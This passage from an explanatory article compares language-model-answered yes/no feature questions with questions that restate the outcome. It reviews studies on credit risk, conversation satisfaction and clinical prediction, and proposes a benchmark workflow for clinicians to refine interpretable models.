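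Their reading also gave them material for better questions. "Has the patient refused an invasive treatment?" and "Did the surgeon remove all of the visible tumor?" are both easy to check in the notes. The question about refusal would suit a reader outside the treating team.

### Letting a language model revise the features

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tried to improve the questions automatically. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no questions for a task and answers them for every text, and a logistic regression makes a prediction from the answers. Claude then receives the coefficients, the most common mistakes and the effect of removing each question. It keeps the strongest questions and rewrites the others. A new list replaces the old one only if it predicts better in cross-validation, and the process runs for 15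 rounds.

Their prompt requires every feature to be "concrete and directly extractable". The model must look for specific words, phrases, names or sentence patterns, and must not use counting, ratios or subjective judgement. Following these rules would exclude "Is this applicant likely to default?", even though the prompt contains nothing about restating the outcome.

The table shows the percentage of test cases that each method classified correctly.

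| Task | Direct prediction | First draft of features | Evolved features | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 2 classes | 50.7 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| Emotion in online comments, 7 classes | 38.7 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| News topic, 4 classes | 89.7 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 |

On credit risk, direct prediction was no better than chance. It labelled about 80% of applicants as risky when only half were, and it correctly identified 80% to 84% of the risky applicants but only 14% to 26% of the safe ones. Those rates give an AUROC of about 0.5, so no coefficient or intercept could have fixed it. A graded answer might have contained more information, but Butler and colleagues didn't test one.

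The evolved features for credit risk were thresholds, such as whether the applicant was using more than 40% of their available revolving credit. A loan officer can check that against the credit report and dispute it. But the researchers had converted the original data from a table of numbers into text. They didn't include a regression fitted to the numbers themselves, which might have done as well or better.

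On news topics, direct prediction outperformed the features by more than eight percentage points, even though some features nearly named the topic. The four topics were world news, sports, business, and science and technology, and a language model needs little training to recognise a sports story. The feature with the largest weight was a question about sports terms, such as the names of athletes and leagues. Requiring features to be concrete therefore doesn't guarantee that they are distinct from the outcome.

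Each test set had only about 100 cases, and the researchers averaged the results over three splits of the data. The differences on credit risk and news are large enough to take seriously, but the difference on emotion is small compared with the variation between splits. The comparison also favoured the features, because the model used labelled examples to write them and the regression was fitted to more, while direct prediction used none.

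### Giving both kinds of question the same training data

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage in a different field. People asked an AI assistant about Microsoft's cloud service and then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation. One was about how satisfied the user would be, which is the outcome being predicted. The other eight were about specific qualities, such as whether the assistant cited sources or repeated itself.

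The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the ratings from GPT's answers, using 741 ratings of artificial conversations, and tested it on 223 real ones. In the table, the error is the typical distance between the predicted rating and the user's rating, in points. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 0.82.

| GPT's answers used | Error | Correlation with users' ratings |
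|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction question, no training | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Satisfaction question, trained | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Eight specific questions, trained | 0.554 | 0.287 |
| All nine, trained | 0.422 | 0.350 |

Training improved the satisfaction question's predictions a little, but the eight specific questions still predicted much better with the same training data. The full list predicted less well without the restating question, but leaving out the question about whether the assistant cited sources weakened it more, reducing the correlation to 0.075.

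The order of the rows is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, because the two measures are hard to reconcile. An error half that of a constant guess would normally correspond to a correlation of about 0.86. The network also had hidden layers and separate weights for each rater, so nobody could interpret its coefficients the way they could CHiLL's.

Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network the users' own answers to the eight specific questions, which raised the correlation to 0.72. Much of the loss therefore came from GPT-3.5's poor answers rather than the choice of questions. A model that answered the questions better would reduce this part of the loss, though it would probably also improve the direct answer.

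### Why the winner changes with the outcome

When a question restates the outcome, the language model can use the whole text to answer it, but it weighs the facts using only general knowledge. A list of distinct questions captures only the facts it covers, but the weights are fitted to data from people whose outcomes are known. Restating the outcome tends to predict better when the language model's own judgement of it is already good, as with news topics and, in CHiLL, death. Distinct questions can predict better when that judgement is poor and the list covers the facts that matter.

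For the 1,000 made-up patients with shock, cancer, both or neither, a list of questions about those conditions can predict death better or worse than a question that restates the outcome, depending on whether the list is complete. Suppose the language model leaves cancer out when it estimates the risk of death. Asking it directly for that risk gives an AUROC of 0.699. A list that asks about both conditions gives 0.773, and a list that asks only about cancer gives 0.675.

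In terms of information, write *r̂* for the direct answer, *F* for all the answers to the distinct questions, and *Y* for the outcome. If each model uses its inputs as well as possible, the cost of choosing the list is

$$\text{cost} = I(Y;\hat r) - I(Y;F)$$

where *I* is the amount by which the answers reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The cost is negative whenever the list contains more information than the direct answer. Nothing about being distinct from the outcome makes it positive.

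The readmission result in the study by Anderson and colleagues fits this pattern less well. GPT's three general answers predicted readmission better than 70 record features did, although language models judged readmission badly in the other two studies. The discharge summaries may have contained more useful information than the tables, and the fitted weights may have helped. The pattern is a reasonable starting guess for a new outcome, but it doesn't replace measuring both.

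### Searching for questions that recover the accuracy

If a list of distinct questions predicts less well because it leaves something out, a better search for questions should help. The Bayesian concept bottleneck models that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024 use a search that limits the harm from a language model's bad suggestions.

The search begins with a short list of questions and removes one. It shows the language model which phrases go with the outcome in a random part of the training data, and the model suggests a replacement. The rest of the training data then determines the chance of accepting it. In the simplest version, that chance is

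$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{new list})}{P(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{old list})}\right)$$

with both probabilities also using the outcomes in the first part. A better question always gets in. One that makes the held-out outcomes 0.7 times as probable gets in 70% of the time, which helps the search to escape from a mediocre list. The final prediction averages over the lists that the search has visited, so a designer can see which questions appear in nearly all of them and which are interchangeable.

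Feng and colleagues tested the method at a hospital that already had a model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. That model used lab results and nursing measurements, and its AUROC was 0.60. They kept its risk score as an input and added four questions about the clinical notes, which raised the AUROC to 0.64. Two other ways of finding questions with a language model gave 0.59. But the test had only 500 patients, and the 95% interval for the new model ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain.

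One simulation used real clinical notes and an artificial outcome generated from five facts about each patient, such as smoking and retirement. With 400 notes to learn from, the search predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five correct questions from the start. Distinct questions therefore need not reduce predictive power when an outcome depends on a few checkable facts.

The method does not exclude questions that restate the outcome. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search settles on the most predictive list once it has enough data, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. If the language model suggests a question that restates the outcome and answers it well, the search will keep that question because it is predictive.

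One of their experiments, on photos of birds, suggests a partial remedy. They replaced species names with codes and asked for questions that would predict an unnamed label. A language model can't easily paraphrase a target it isn't given, although it may infer the target from the phrases in its input. A designer could also build a preference for distinct questions into the *prior*, the assumption about which questions are plausible before the data come in. In *Bayesian Priors From Large Language Models Make Clinical Prediction Models More Interpretable*, Feng, Zier and colleagues have a language model rate existing record features for clinical relevance and use the ratings as a prior. Relevance alone would favor a question that restates the target, so the ratings would also need to cover distinctness.

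Doctors can also suggest features that a search has missed. In the kidney injury project, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in the round that added questions about the surgery. Feng and colleagues compared the final ten questions with 30 that an AI system had suggested in a single attempt. On later patients, the ten questions scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the 30. In the prostate cancer study by Wang and colleagues, features that clinicians defined and extracted by hand also beat every automatic text representation, but this is weak evidence because the study had only 11 recurrences.

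None of these studies measured whether people make better decisions with one kind of question than with the other. The closest evidence is the clinicians' comments in the readmission project, but those are only opinions about a list. To measure the benefit, a study would have to give some clinicians the restating question's answer and others the distinct answers, with the same predicted risk, and compare how often each group chooses a suitable treatment or notices an extraction error. Without such a study, a designer can measure the accuracy lost but not the benefit to the reader.

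### Keeping the restating question as a benchmark

A restating question can serve as a benchmark without being in the model. The designer has the extractor answer it for every patient in the development data, but fits the readable model to the distinct questions alone. A much higher AUROC for the restating question than for the model suggests that the list of distinct questions is missing something, and the patients on whom the two disagree can show what it is.

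To make the predictions comparable, the designer first fits a coefficient and an intercept to the benchmark's answers. The designer then sorts the patients by the benchmark's log-odds minus the list's. Suppose the list gives one man a 10% risk of dying within a year and the benchmark gives him 50%. The log-odds are −2.2 and 0, so the difference is 2.2. For a woman with 40% from the list and 10% from the benchmark, the difference is −1.8. These two patients belong near opposite ends of the ranking, where the predictions disagree most.

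A clinician reads the records at both ends, looking for a fact that could explain the disagreement. The clinician isn't told who died, because knowing the outcome makes it easy to find reasons for it. The right response depends on what the clinician finds.

| What the record contains | What to do |
|---|---|
| A relevant fact that no question covers | Write a new distinct question |
| A fact that the extractor missed or misread | Reword the question or improve the extractor |
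| A "yes" that hides how severe the finding is | Use the measured value, or ask about severity |
| A statement of the outcome, or text written after it | Remove the text and run both models again |
| A colleague's decision or expectation | Add a question only if the reader doesn't already know |
| Nothing that supports the benchmark | Leave the list alone |

Perhaps the man's notes record that he has refused a heart operation, and the woman's record that her surgeon removed a tumor completely. Those facts would lead to the two questions that Anderson and colleagues' reading suggested. The clinician should look for the same kind of fact in several records before adding a question, since a single case can be a coincidence. Each new question has to pass the same checks as the original ones.

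The designer refits the model with the new questions and measures the gap again. A few rounds are probably enough. Butler and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first few accepted revisions, and the hospital teams stopped after three or four. Revising can also make predictions worse, as it may have done on news topics, where the evolved features scored slightly lower than the first draft. The final AUROC should therefore be measured on patients whose records were not used in the revisions.

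This arrangement needs a benchmark that predicts well. For readmission in CHiLL, direct prediction scored 0.579 and the list 0.626, so the clinician would have spent most of the time reading the benchmark's mistakes. The 30,000-word model, at 0.694, would have been a better benchmark. A trained model is also a useful benchmark for predicting death, because a list that matched direct prediction's 0.816 would still have been well below BERT's 0.874.

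None of the studies above tests the whole arrangement, but parts of it have worked. Anderson and colleagues found specific reasons by reading the patient cases on which two models differed most. The teams that worked on head and kidney injuries improved their lists by revising them after reviewing wrong predictions and individual answers.

Sometimes a gap in accuracy will remain after several rounds. Adding the restating question to the formula would recover some accuracy, but it would also distort the other coefficients, as it did for shock and cancer. To preserve the meaning of the coefficients, the hospital can instead show the benchmark's estimate, labelled as the language model's own judgement, next to the formula's prediction. If the two differ widely, the doctor knows to open the chart.
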